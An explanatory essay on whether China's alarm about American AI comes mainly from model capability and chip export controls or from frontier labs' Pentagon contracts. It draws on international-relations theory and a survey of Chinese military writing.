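# Does China react to American AI capability and chip controls, or to AI companies' defense contracts?

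## What is the dispute, and who is "Beijing"?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier labs are the companies that build them. American labs, including OpenAI and Google, now sell these models to the US military. Critics say the sales feed a military AI race with China. Others reply that China's government already had enough reasons for alarm: the growing abilities of American models, American limits on the chips Chinese firms may buy, and American talk of a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

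Both sides make claims about threat perception, meaning a government's judgment of how much harm another state could do to it and how likely that state is to try. If the critics are right, a lab that refuses military work makes a Chinese response a little less likely. Otherwise, the refusal has almost no effect on Beijing, whatever its other merits.

### The Pentagon agreements and the chip controls

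OpenAI dropped a ban on military applications from its usage policy early in 2024. That November, in the week of the US presidential election, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense and national security agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the defense contractor Palantir to offer Claude to similar agencies. Both moves were firsts for the companies, according to the newsletter Nonzero. Scientific American reports that Palantir's platform could hold data up to the "secret" level and that Claude became, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems.

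On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced larger contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Actual spending can be far lower. The office's chief said the models would serve "our warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and office work.

The Pentagon at first accepted Anthropic's restrictions on use. Its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 then required officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts within 180 days, according to an analysis from the University of Oxford. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to sever ties unless Anthropic allowed "all lawful uses", according to Metz (2026) in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Anthropic insisted on two limits: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Hegseth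 declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep military contractors from using its products, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal shortly afterwards. Hours after Hegseth's declaration, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to Duffy in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. A defense contract and the use of a model in operations are separate events, and in this case the use continued after relations had broken down.

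On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* allows "lawful operational use" and describes the deals as a step toward "an AI-first fighting force". The models go onto two kinds of network, one for secret data and one for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic was not on the list, and a Pentagon official told CNBC that day that the company remained a supply chain risk (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). But the Pentagon's break with Anthropic has never been complete. By August the Air Force had told its contractors to pause removing Anthropic's software, and the National Security Agency was testing the company's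 Mythos model, which has strong hacking ability, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

Chip export controls are American rules that ban or require licenses for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The chips include the Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 classes listed in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The controls limit China's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. But Washington has loosened them repeatedly and now lets Nvidia ship the H200 to China under certain conditions.

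### The view that the contracts add little

According to the capability-and-chips view, the gap in AI ability is what should worry Chinese planners. The argument is that a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous to China whether or not its maker has a Pentagon contract, because a cautious government in Beijing will assume that Washington can get American technology when it wants to. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown University professor and former National Security Council official, gave this view some support in the August article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. He said Chinese officials "realize there is a gap in capability" and seem readier to talk about limits on AI than about nuclear arms or missile defense.

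The chip controls take compute away from Chinese firms, which a contract between two American parties cannot do. Talk of a race may also influence Beijing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Their example of that narrative is a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

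Anthropic's reputation in China is the most striking evidence on this side. In the same week that the company refused the Pentagon's terms, Beijing regarded it as the most hawkish American lab, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. The grievances were Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers, its lobbying for tighter limits on compute, and its charge that three Chinese labs had copied Claude by training on its answers. Refusing the Pentagon's terms did not remove these grievances. But ChinaTalk relied mostly on social media and technology columns, and complaints of hypocrisy there are weak evidence of what Chinese generals fear.

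Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, disputes in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the US and China are in a spending "arms race", since AI takes up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is adopting AI in any case. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that researchers who went through thousands of PLA procurement documents found prototypes for autonomous vehicles, cyber-operations and satellite targeting. Those researchers want closer ties between American labs and the Pentagon.

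The final step, that the contracts add little to Beijing's alarm, is a reconstruction from these separate arguments, as is the opening premise about what a cautious government would assume.

### The view that military integration changes how Beijing reads American intentions

AI models are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The same model can summarize a sales report or a surveillance feed, and other states have trouble telling which use they are seeing. Scholars call the ease of telling them apart distinguishability. According to the military-integration view, Chinese analysts had some reason to treat new American models as mainly commercial products while labs forbade military use, and defense contracts remove that reason. The official wording also makes the military purpose explicit, as in a press release announcing an "AI-first fighting force". In its dispute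 with Anthropic, the US government then punished a supplier for asking for two limits.

American critics have come close to making this argument. Nonzero complained in 2024 that the AI industry was enlisting in a Cold War against China when the two countries needed to cooperate on AI, and it blamed the chip controls as well as the Pentagon work. *AI Safety Meets the War Machine*, a column from 2026, predicts that sophisticated opponents will have to build their own national security AI, "with the result being a full-tilt arms race". The column is about American military use of AI, which is a stronger provocation than signing a contract. The link between the two, that a contract changes Beijing's estimate of what Washington intends to do, is again a reconstruction. A Chinese commentator cited in Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* supplies part of that link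 by warning that forced militarization blurs the line between the commercial and military sectors.

A good argument for this view is that if ties between companies and the military are informative about China, they should be informative about the United States too. American officials have warned for years that Chinese technology companies must assist their country's military and intelligence services if told to. They also treat military-civil fusion, China's official policy of joining civilian and military industry and research, as a reason for suspicion. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* documents how Chinese analysts now direct the same criticism at the United States.

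The same Atlantic Council survey contains the best reply. Many of the Chinese commentators it covers think that a state will always override a company's safeguards once a technology matters in war. Anyone who already believed that before 2024 would have learned little from the companies' defense contracts.

### Total alarm and added alarm

People who argue about this often treat two questions as one: what accounts for most of Beijing's alarm, and how much one more defense contract adds to it. Answering the first question does not answer the second.

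To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese planners rate the harm American AI could do at 100 and the chance that Washington would try at 10 percent, and that their alarm is the product of the two, which is 10. A new model doubles the possible harm, so alarm rises to 20. The lab that built it then signs with the Pentagon, the planners raise the chance to 12 percent, and alarm reaches 24. The model accounts for 10 of the 14 points of increase, so capability explains most of it, but the contract still raised alarm by a fifth. If the lab had signed before the new model came out, the same revision would have added 2 points instead of 4, which suggests that contracts could add more to alarm as models improve.

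The multiplication is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on how likely Beijing already thought hostile use was. If Beijing takes hostile use for granted, the chance is near 100 percent and no contract can raise it much. The two views probably differ mainly on how settled China's judgment of American intentions was before the labs signed any contracts.

Two facts reduce the added effect of any single agreement. First, CDAO noted in its July 2025 announcement that military users already had access to generative models through an Army platform and through Maven, a system that analyzes intelligence. Second, companies can replace one another. OpenAI stepped in almost as soon as Anthropic fell out with Hegseth, so Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon's access to frontier AI largely intact. Any one lab's decision could therefore have almost no effect, even if the combined effect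 of all the labs working for the military is large.

The causes are also hard to separate because they tend to occur together. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for blocking adversaries' access to chips and for a coalition of democracies to "achieve robust military superiority" through AI. The Palantir partnership followed the next month. A Chinese reader alarmed by Anthropic at the end of that year could have been reacting to any of the three. The February 2026 break helps separate them because Anthropic was then still hawkish on chips but out of favor at the Pentagon.

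If the capability-and-chips view is right, Chinese statements and military purchases should change in response to model releases, chip rules and speeches about AGI, and Chinese officials should treat labs much the same whether or not they have Pentagon contracts. If the military-integration view is right, China's behavior should change after the defense deals of November 2024, July 2025 or May 2026. Chinese officials would start to describe particular companies as parts of the American military, or penalize them for it, or the PLA would cite the deals to justify its own purchases.

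### Who speaks for China

Testing those predictions requires deciding whose statements count as Beijing's. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, judges a comment's authority by its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) bases its guide on this rule and related work by Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment. It ranks leaders' speeches and ministry spokespeople's statements highest and gives much less weight to articles by individual scholars.

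| Voice | Standing | Use and limits as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Sets policy; Xi Jinping heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces | The strongest evidence, but usually too general to touch on a company's contract |
| Foreign ministry | States the diplomatic position | Often answers whatever a reporter happened to ask |
| Commerce ministry | Runs trade policy, including China's own export restrictions | Its notices can be acts of retaliation as well as words |
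| Defense ministry | Speaks for the military in public but does not command it | Official on military matters, with foreign audiences in mind |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence, under Chen Yixin | Its job is to find foreign threats, so its warnings need some discounting |
| PLA Daily | Newspaper of the Central Military Commission | Editorials carry the institution's authority; signed articles carry less |
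| Military academics | Teach officers and help to write doctrine | Textbooks show what officers learn; a single article may be only a proposal |
| University experts | No official authority | Show which opinions the Party tolerates, and sometimes what officials are discussing |

Chinese press sources also differ in authority. An editorial in the People's Daily represents the view of the Party's Central Committee. Commentaries published there under the pen name "Zhong Sheng", a pun on "voice of China", are less authoritative, and Swaine later downgraded them further, to a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily but is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent's views. Foreign journalists still quote it constantly. After Donald Trump's telephone call with Taiwan's president in 2016, for example, the Guardian based a headline about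 taking Taiwan by force on a Global Times editorial. Official statements can take hours or a couple of days to appear, and strident commentary fills the gap until then.

PLA Daily has high standing and an open propaganda purpose. Since 2018 it has belonged to a military media center that also runs the defense ministry's website, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026). The newspaper's own annual report describes some of its coverage as guiding public opinion in support of China's political, diplomatic and military struggles. Its articles about American military AI may therefore show what the high command wants soldiers to believe, not necessarily what it fears.

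Military textbooks are more useful because they have a narrower readership. According to China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, is a core text for senior officers, and its 2020 revision added material on "intelligentization". Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command.

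University experts' ties to policymaking are the hardest to judge. Some of these experts advise officials, and outsiders struggle to tell the well informed from those who merely publish a lot, as The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* points out. *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications* (Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy, 2021) offers a way to judge how relevant a Chinese scholar's work is to policy. Where an article appears can also help. In February 2025, the People's Daily ran an essay by the scholar Zhu Qichao on the ethics of autonomous weapons, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that decision-makers considered the question open.

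Even the most authoritative statements can be hard to interpret. Party documents promise "world-class forces" by mid-century without defining the phrase, and leaders often address domestic audiences. The Asan Forum recommends checking what Chinese officials say against what China builds and does. Xi pledged in 2015 that China would not militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite images soon showed that it was doing so. A ministry's complaint about a Pentagon contract is likewise stronger evidence when a sanction or a military purchase follows it.

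## Do states judge a rival by what it can do or by what it seems to intend?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether governments judge a threat mainly by a rival's power or by its apparent intentions. If Beijing looks mainly at power, American models and chip controls will alarm it far more than a lab's contract with the Pentagon. If it looks mainly at intentions, the contract may matter a good deal.

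### The security dilemma and the sources of threat

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, wrote the standard account of the security dilemma in 1978. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so the other state responds in kind. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford graduate thesis (Kot, 2025), explains why this happens. No authority stands above states to protect them, and no government can be certain whether a neighbor wants to keep what it has or take more. Weapons that a country buys for defense often look like weapons for attack, so its neighbor arms as a precaution. Both may end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight.

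Realists, the scholars who put this insecurity at the center of world politics, disagree about how a government should handle it. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that it must assume the worst about other states' intentions, so only their power is worth measuring. On that account, Beijing learns nothing from a Pentagon contract that it had not already assumed. Defensive realists think governments can learn about each other's intentions from their actions, and that ignoring a rival's credible restraint could be irrational.

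Stephen Walt's 1987 balance-of-threat theory covers both capabilities and perceived intentions. Walt names four sources of threat: a state's total resources, its geographic closeness, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive others believe it to be. Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024), in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, note that Walt did not rank the four and thought nobody could say in advance which would matter most in a given case. Walt did expect perceived intentions to matter especially when states choose allies.

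Papageorgiou and colleagues use the theory to explain Western fears of Chinese technology. They count China's military-civil fusion as a source of offensive capability, because it affects how fast new technology reaches the armed forces. They treat cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation as evidence of aggressive intentions. If Chinese analysts sorted the evidence about the United States in the same way, they would count a lab's defense contract first as an increase in what the American military can do. A Chinese officer could then object strongly to the contract without having changed their view of Washington's intentions.

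### Leaders and intelligence services look at different things

Theorists mostly argue about what governments ought to look at. To find out what they did look at, Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She tested three explanations:

- **Capabilities.** Observers infer a rival's intentions from the size and growth of its forces.
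- **Behavior.** Observers watch for costly signals, meaning acts that reveal intentions because a state with different intentions would find them too expensive to imitate. Withdrawing an army from a foreign war is a costly signal. A friendly speech is not.
- **Selective attention.** This is Yarhi-Milo's own explanation. Political leaders rely on vivid experience, above all face-to-face meetings, and read everything else through what they already believe. Intelligence services rely on military inventories, because tracking those is what they do best.

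Her first case is the collapse of détente under Jimmy Carter. Soviet forces were growing throughout, yet the president and his two main advisers hardly mentioned this when they explained their views of Soviet intentions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, turned pessimistic because of Soviet conduct in Africa, including the intervention in Ethiopia. In February 1978 he gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, with no entry for military capabilities. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw the Ethiopian intervention as opportunism. Carter wavered until Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal, because he believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June. Vance still thought the invasion was an aberration. The intelligence agencies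 based their judgments of Soviet intentions on the military balance, and those that rated Soviet strength more highly also expected more aggression.

During Ronald Reagan's second term, Mikhail Gorbachev sent reassuring signals. He accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles, began to pull out of Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections at home. By mid-1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds about Soviet intentions. Reagan repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits, which Gorbachev could make without giving anything up. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary until 1987, had begun with harder views and met the Soviet leaders less often, and none of the concessions changed his mind. The intelligence agencies saw that the Soviet military was still modernizing. They treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics and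 did not revise their estimates until mid-1989.

The third case is Britain and Nazi Germany. By mid-1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded from Germany's past actions and from what Hitler and other Germans wrote and said that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing he would keep his word. He gave up that belief only when German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The military chiefs used the pace of German rearmament to judge when the danger would come, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. This is the weakest of the three cases for the claim about intelligence services, because judging political intentions was the Foreign Office's job, not the chiefs'.

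All three cases show Western democracies watching dictatorships. Yarhi-Milo explains that records from non-democracies are too poor to repeat the exercise, so nobody has tested the pattern on a government like China's. If it holds there, different parts of the Chinese state may be alarmed by different things. PLA planners and the Ministry of State Security would concentrate on hacking ability and chip supplies, whatever contracts American companies signed. Xi Jinping would respond more to dramatic events and to meetings with American presidents. The bombing of Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools was far more dramatic than a software contract, and it may have impressed Chinese leaders more than all the contracts together.

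Her cases also give labs that refuse military work reason to doubt that refusing will reassure a rival. Officials who already distrusted a rival discounted its reassuring acts, for instance as deception or a product of domestic politics. A Chinese official who distrusts Washington could easily dismiss Anthropic's refusal as a quarrel among Americans.

### Telling civilian from military technology

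Jervis argued that rivals cooperate more easily when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), apply this idea to telling military uses of a technology from civilian ones. In their account, how easily a rival can do this depends on the technology's physical properties and on how people develop and deploy it. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. When the technologies are similar, the way they are deployed can still show which use is military. In the 1970s, civilian space rockets and military missiles had much in common, but the rockets stood above ground at launch centers while the missiles sat in silos at isolated sites.

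Vaynman and Volpe add a second property, integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Arms control requires inspections, and the more widely a country uses a technology, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will see while checking on one weapon. They examined 24 military technologies and found that states had almost never managed to limit those that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. They call this combination a "dead zone". Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, but it has few uses, so governments have been able to accept intrusive inspections.

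Frontier AI appears to belong in the dead zone, because it has no visible feature that marks it as military and both offices and armies use it. Of the features on Vaynman and Volpe's list, a defense contract changes only deployment. Beijing learns from the contract that the American military will have a particular model, but not which other models remain civilian. Vaynman and Volpe are writing about arms control, however, and do not try to show that governments become more afraid when they can't distinguish military from civilian technology.

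Kot argues that when a government cannot tell what a rival will do with a technology, it may plan mainly for the worst case and treat the civilian version as if it were already a weapon. But Kot thinks scholars have paid too much attention to the technology and too little to the country that owns it. Washington worries less about Taiwan's longstanding dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress, so the properties of chips cannot fully explain its concern.

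Kot therefore adds two features of a country, state-business relations and civil-military integration. The first is how far private companies must serve the government's aims, and the second is how far civilian and military industry share technology, staff and factories. Foreign governments also judge individual companies, and Kot lists what they might check, including defense contracts, a history of cooperation with the military, executives with military backgrounds and state ownership. American labs now have defense contracts, and Kot mentions their turn toward defense work as the sort of change that can make a country's civilian and military spheres look less separate.

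The thesis tests the argument on American policy toward China, using the strictness of export controls as a measure of American fear. In the 1990s, Washington distinguished between civilian and military buyers in China. Rules from 1996 let exporters sell computers without a license up to a power limit, which was more than three times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. Market reforms in China made this distinction look workable. Then Xi promoted military-civil fusion and tightened the Party's control over private companies. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organizations that the United States had placed on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for supporting military uses rose from 132 to 712. The chip controls of October 2022 went further and applied to every buyer in China.

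The timing fits Kot's argument, but fear is not the only reason for export controls. When Washington blacklisted the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, for example, it mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and the Trump administration also wanted leverage in trade talks. Kot also raises the more serious objection that a general fear of China could have produced both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies are indistinguishable from the army. To rule that out, a researcher would need to compare two periods in which hostility was equal but companies were easier to tell apart from the army in one than in the other, and Kot doubts that such periods exist.

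### Turning the argument round

If Beijing judges the United States as Washington has judged China, each defense contract would make American labs look less civilian. So would signs that the government can force companies to cooperate, such as the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and its punishment of Anthropic for resisting. China would first penalize particular labs for their military ties by adding them to its lists of distrusted foreign companies, which Kot says are partly modeled on the American ones. If the contracts kept spreading, China would eventually treat all American AI as military.

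Nobody has shown that this is happening. Kot left China's perceptions out of the study, partly because China's view of the United States "appears more stable", with suspicion throughout, which leaves less change to explain. Kot describes the omission as a weakness. Several details in the thesis also suggest that Beijing never believed the American technology sector was civilian. Marxist theory rejects the separation of business from the state, and Chinese planners have regarded the American defense industry as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, found that military-civil fusion drew on close study of how the Pentagon works with private companies.

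These hints are inconclusive. An officer who knew that aircraft makers serve the Pentagon could still have thought of OpenAI in 2023 as a maker of chatbots. The Anthropic dispute can also plausibly be read two ways. The government punished the company for refusing, which suggests that American firms are subordinate to the state, but the company did refuse and kept operating, which suggests that they have some independence.

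In Kot's history, American officials also cared little about the difference between civilian and military buyers once they had decided whether to trust China. After China entered the Korean War, Washington embargoed all trade with it, assuming that anything China gained would eventually help its army. In the 1980s, when Washington wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, it sold China weapons technology directly. Beijing could also care little about the difference if it has already decided whether to trust the United States.

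### How much a contract adds

Multiplying capability by the believed chance of hostile use, as in the earlier example, also shows how much settled distrust matters. Suppose capability is 100 and, again for illustration, there are two groups of Chinese planners. News of a defense contract raises the distrustful group's estimate of the chance from 0.9 to 0.98, so the product rises from 90 to 98. The same news raises the undecided group's estimate from 0.4 to 0.9, so the product rises from 40 to 90.

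| Planners | Contract adds, at capability 100 | Contract adds, at capability 200 | Doubling capability from 100 adds, with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful (0.9 to 0.98) | 8 | 16 | 90 |
| Undecided (0.4 to 0.9) | 50 | 100 | 40 |

In this model, a doubling of capability matters about eleven times as much as the contract to distrustful planners, but less than the contract to undecided ones. The dispute therefore depends on how likely Beijing thought hostile use was before the contract. The contract can outweigh a doubling of capability only if it more than doubles that believed chance, which is impossible if the chance was already one half or higher.

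The contract was stronger evidence for the undecided planners than for the distrustful ones, however. It raised the odds from 2:3 to 9:1 for the undecided, a factor of 13.5, and from 9:1 to 49:1 for the distrustful, a factor of about 5.4. If the smaller factor had applied to both groups, the undecided would have reached a probability of only about 0.78, a rise of 38 points instead of 50. That is still almost five times the 8-point rise among the distrustful, so the starting belief matters a great deal even when the evidence is equally strong.

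The size of the multiple depends on how much more likely a hostile United States is to sign such a contract than a peaceful United States would be. For an agreement about office work, the difference is probably small, since any large organization wants help with paperwork. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a better candidate for a costly signal. Washington was willing to risk its access to a leading lab rather than accept a limit on fully autonomous weapons, and a government with no interest in such weapons would have had less reason to take that risk.

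Doubling capability also doubles the contract's effect in both rows, so a deal that hardly mattered when models wrote mediocre memos could matter more once models can break into computer networks.

Multiplying capability by the believed chance of hostile use leaves some things out. A contract can raise both, because it gives the model to people with weapons. Rising capability might also change beliefs about intentions, if Chinese planners think that states become more aggressive as they grow stronger. Yarhi-Milo also found that some officials, such as Weinberger, did not revise their beliefs at all when they received strong evidence, which no calculation of odds would predict.

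### What each view predicts

| Where to look | If capability and chips drive Chinese alarm | If military integration adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese views before 2024 | Already assume that the Pentagon can use any American model | Treat commercial labs as at least partly civilian |
| Timing | Concern rises after model releases, chip rules and speeches about AGI | Concern also rises after defense deals, or after news of a lab's model in combat |
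| Reasons that officials and officers give | Hacking ability, lack of compute, fear of falling behind | The service of named companies to the American military |
| Treatment of different labs | Depends on their models and their stance on chip controls | Pentagon suppliers fare worse than similar labs that refuse |
| PLA purchases | Follow advances in what models can do | Speed up or change direction after the deals, with documents that cite them |
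| Retaliation | Answers chip rules | Names labs or their partners because of defense work |

A rise in Chinese alarm after a Pentagon supplier releases a powerful model would fit both views, since the model's capability or the supplier's defense work could explain it. Evidence that chip controls anger Beijing more than defense deals do would not refute the military-integration view, which is only that the deals add to the alarm. Stronger evidence against that view would be Chinese writing from before the deals that already treated OpenAI and its competitors as arms of the Pentagon.

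### What the evidence can prove

A public statement proves that China took a position on a certain date, but not that its leaders are afraid. If Beijing wants American labs to quit defense work, its spokespeople have reason to sound alarmed whether or not their superiors are. Silence is no easier to interpret, because a government that is buying AI for its own army may prefer not to attack the practice in principle. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as an admission that American models are ahead, are more informative.

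Chinese experts explain their reasoning at length, so their articles are the most likely place to find an argument that a contract changed what China should believe about Washington. But censorship limits what they can publish, and a published article may reflect the approved line more than its author's judgment. A military author who wants money for a new program also benefits from making an American one sound threatening. Older articles are easier to interpret in one respect, because nobody writing in 2022 could have been reacting to later deals.

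Purchases are harder to fake than words because they cost money, but the reason for a purchase may not appear in the published tender. Published tenders also omit anything the PLA buys in secret. Military planning is slow, so a purchase that appears a month after an American contract was probably planned long before it. The PLA also had its own reasons to buy. China's national AI plan made military-civil fusion a core task in 2017, seven years before Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defense agencies. A change in the pace or type of buying would therefore be better evidence of a reaction than the buying itself.

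Retaliation is useful evidence because it usually has a named target, sometimes has a stated reason, and can hurt China too. But governments retaliate where they have leverage. Anthropic already refuses Chinese-controlled customers, so Beijing has few of its sales to cut off, and the absence of a penalty would be weak evidence of how Beijing regards the company. A penalty on a firm with several businesses can also be hard to interpret. SpaceX, for example, sells AI but also runs the Starlink satellite network, which has its own military ties.

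Every kind of evidence is harder to interpret when events coincide. A Chinese complaint from early March 2026 could have been about Hegseth's action against Anthropic, OpenAI's agreement or the attack on Iran, which all happened within about a day of one another. Comparing labs at a single moment avoids some of this problem. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had frontier models, but only OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. The comparison is still imperfect because Beijing also held Anthropic's stance on chip controls against it.

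## What have China's military writers and buyers responded to so far?

Chinese officers and defense engineers wrote about American AI decades before any frontier lab worked for the Pentagon, so their older articles show what drew their attention besides the labs' defense work. The PLA's purchases are also evidence, and some came after the Pentagon agreements of July 2025.

### A survey of 140 articles

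*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a Lancaster University study by Jinghan Zeng, covers the longest period. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count words. Officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote the articles, and most of them worked for Chinese military institutes, universities or companies.

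In the first article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described computer systems that help managers and commanders make decisions. Qian noted how quickly the United States was developing them and thought China should "have some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone wrote about the subject again until 2015. The number of articles then grew quickly but never passed 25 in a year.

Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States. The study gives no comparable percentages for other countries because it counts mentions of them, not articles. The United States was mentioned more often than all the other countries combined. Russia came second, followed by Europe, Japan, Britain and Israel. Some authors thought that China trailed Russia and Israel, as well as the United States, in putting AI to military use.

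China's military writers treated the United States as both a rival and a model. They worried that American progress was widening the gap, so they studied American ideas, policies and even terminology for China to copy. Few wrote as if China were winning, and their usual concern was how to catch up.

The sample contains only public articles, which do not state the PLA's official position. People who write about military AI also tend to believe in it, and dissenters were rare. Two dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The search terms may also exaggerate the rise, because "intelligentization" became an official slogan during the same years. An author who would once have written about automation had reason to put the new word in the title.

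### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

The Lancaster study connects the surge of 2015 and 2016 with two events. In late 2014, US defense secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep the American military ahead through new technology. The first two offsets had relied on nuclear weapons and then on precision-guided weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. Then, in March 2016, the AlphaGo program from Google's DeepMind lab beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo later beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at a summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 (Kania, 2017, *AlphaGo and Beyond*).

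| | Third Offset | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | The Pentagon | A lab owned by Google |
| Stated purpose | Keep the American military ahead of its rivals | Play Go |
| What Chinese military writers concluded | Washington wanted to widen its lead, so China had to catch up | Similar software could help commanders make decisions |

The reaction to the Third Offset strategy supports the military-integration view, because Chinese writers paid close attention to the Pentagon's stated intentions. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers had released the strategy to "widen the gap with potential opponents", and called for urgent military research on AI in China.

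The Third Offset was a defense secretary's strategy for competing with other great powers, so its purpose was much clearer than that of a software contract. Yet Fan Gaoyue, a Chinese defense analyst, reports in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* that Chinese analysts disagreed widely about its rationale. Some thought it was a trap to draw China into an arms race, others a hoax, and others a genuine bid for superiority. If analysts could read an openly military plan in so many ways, a contract that covers both office work and "warfighting" is unlikely to have a single effect on Chinese opinion.

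AlphaGo is better evidence for the capability-and-chips view. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles, published in 2016 with funding from a military research program, explains how AlphaGo worked and how armies might use the same methods. It concludes that AlphaGo's success could transform military decision-making. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, later co-wrote a PLA Daily article on AGI and war. In another 2016 article, Hu argued that an army could make up for a late start in mechanization by replacing its equipment, and in information technology by working at it long enough. He wrote that an army might not get that chance with AI: "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up".

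Hu saw military potential in AlphaGo even though it had no visible military purpose and no Pentagon contract. If other officers reasoned the same way, they would have seen military potential in ChatGPT too, regardless of OpenAI's usage policy.

However, recognizing that a technology has military uses is different from believing that its maker serves the American military. Hu was mostly interested in what AI could do for the PLA. An officer could have learned from AlphaGo that machines would soon help command armies and still have thought of Google as an advertising company. The Lancaster study does not examine whether the writers distinguished American technology companies from the Pentagon, the point on which the two views differ most.

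If alarm is the possible harm multiplied by the chance of hostile use, as described earlier, AlphaGo mainly raised the possible harm, while the Third Offset could raise both. The study cannot establish which event mattered more. Publications began to increase in 2015, before AlphaGo's match against Lee, which suggests that the Third Offset prompted the initial increase. But so few articles appeared each year that a handful of enthusiastic authors could account for it. AI was also improving quickly worldwide in those years, and Chinese officers would probably have noticed without either event.

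### The White House reports and China's AI plan

Later in 2016, the White House published the report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a companion plan for government research. Many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was about to make AI a national priority. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aims to make China a leading AI power by 2030 and calls for AI in military command, war simulation and defense equipment. Military-civil fusion is one of its six main tasks.

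American analysts noticed strong similarities between the Chinese plan and the White House documents, in both broad goals and particular recommendations. The Lancaster study concludes that China "swiftly emulated" the American approach. The timing and the resemblance make some copying likely. But the study acknowledges that several Chinese AI initiatives were older than the White House reports, so the reports can at most have sped up or shaped a policy that was already under way.

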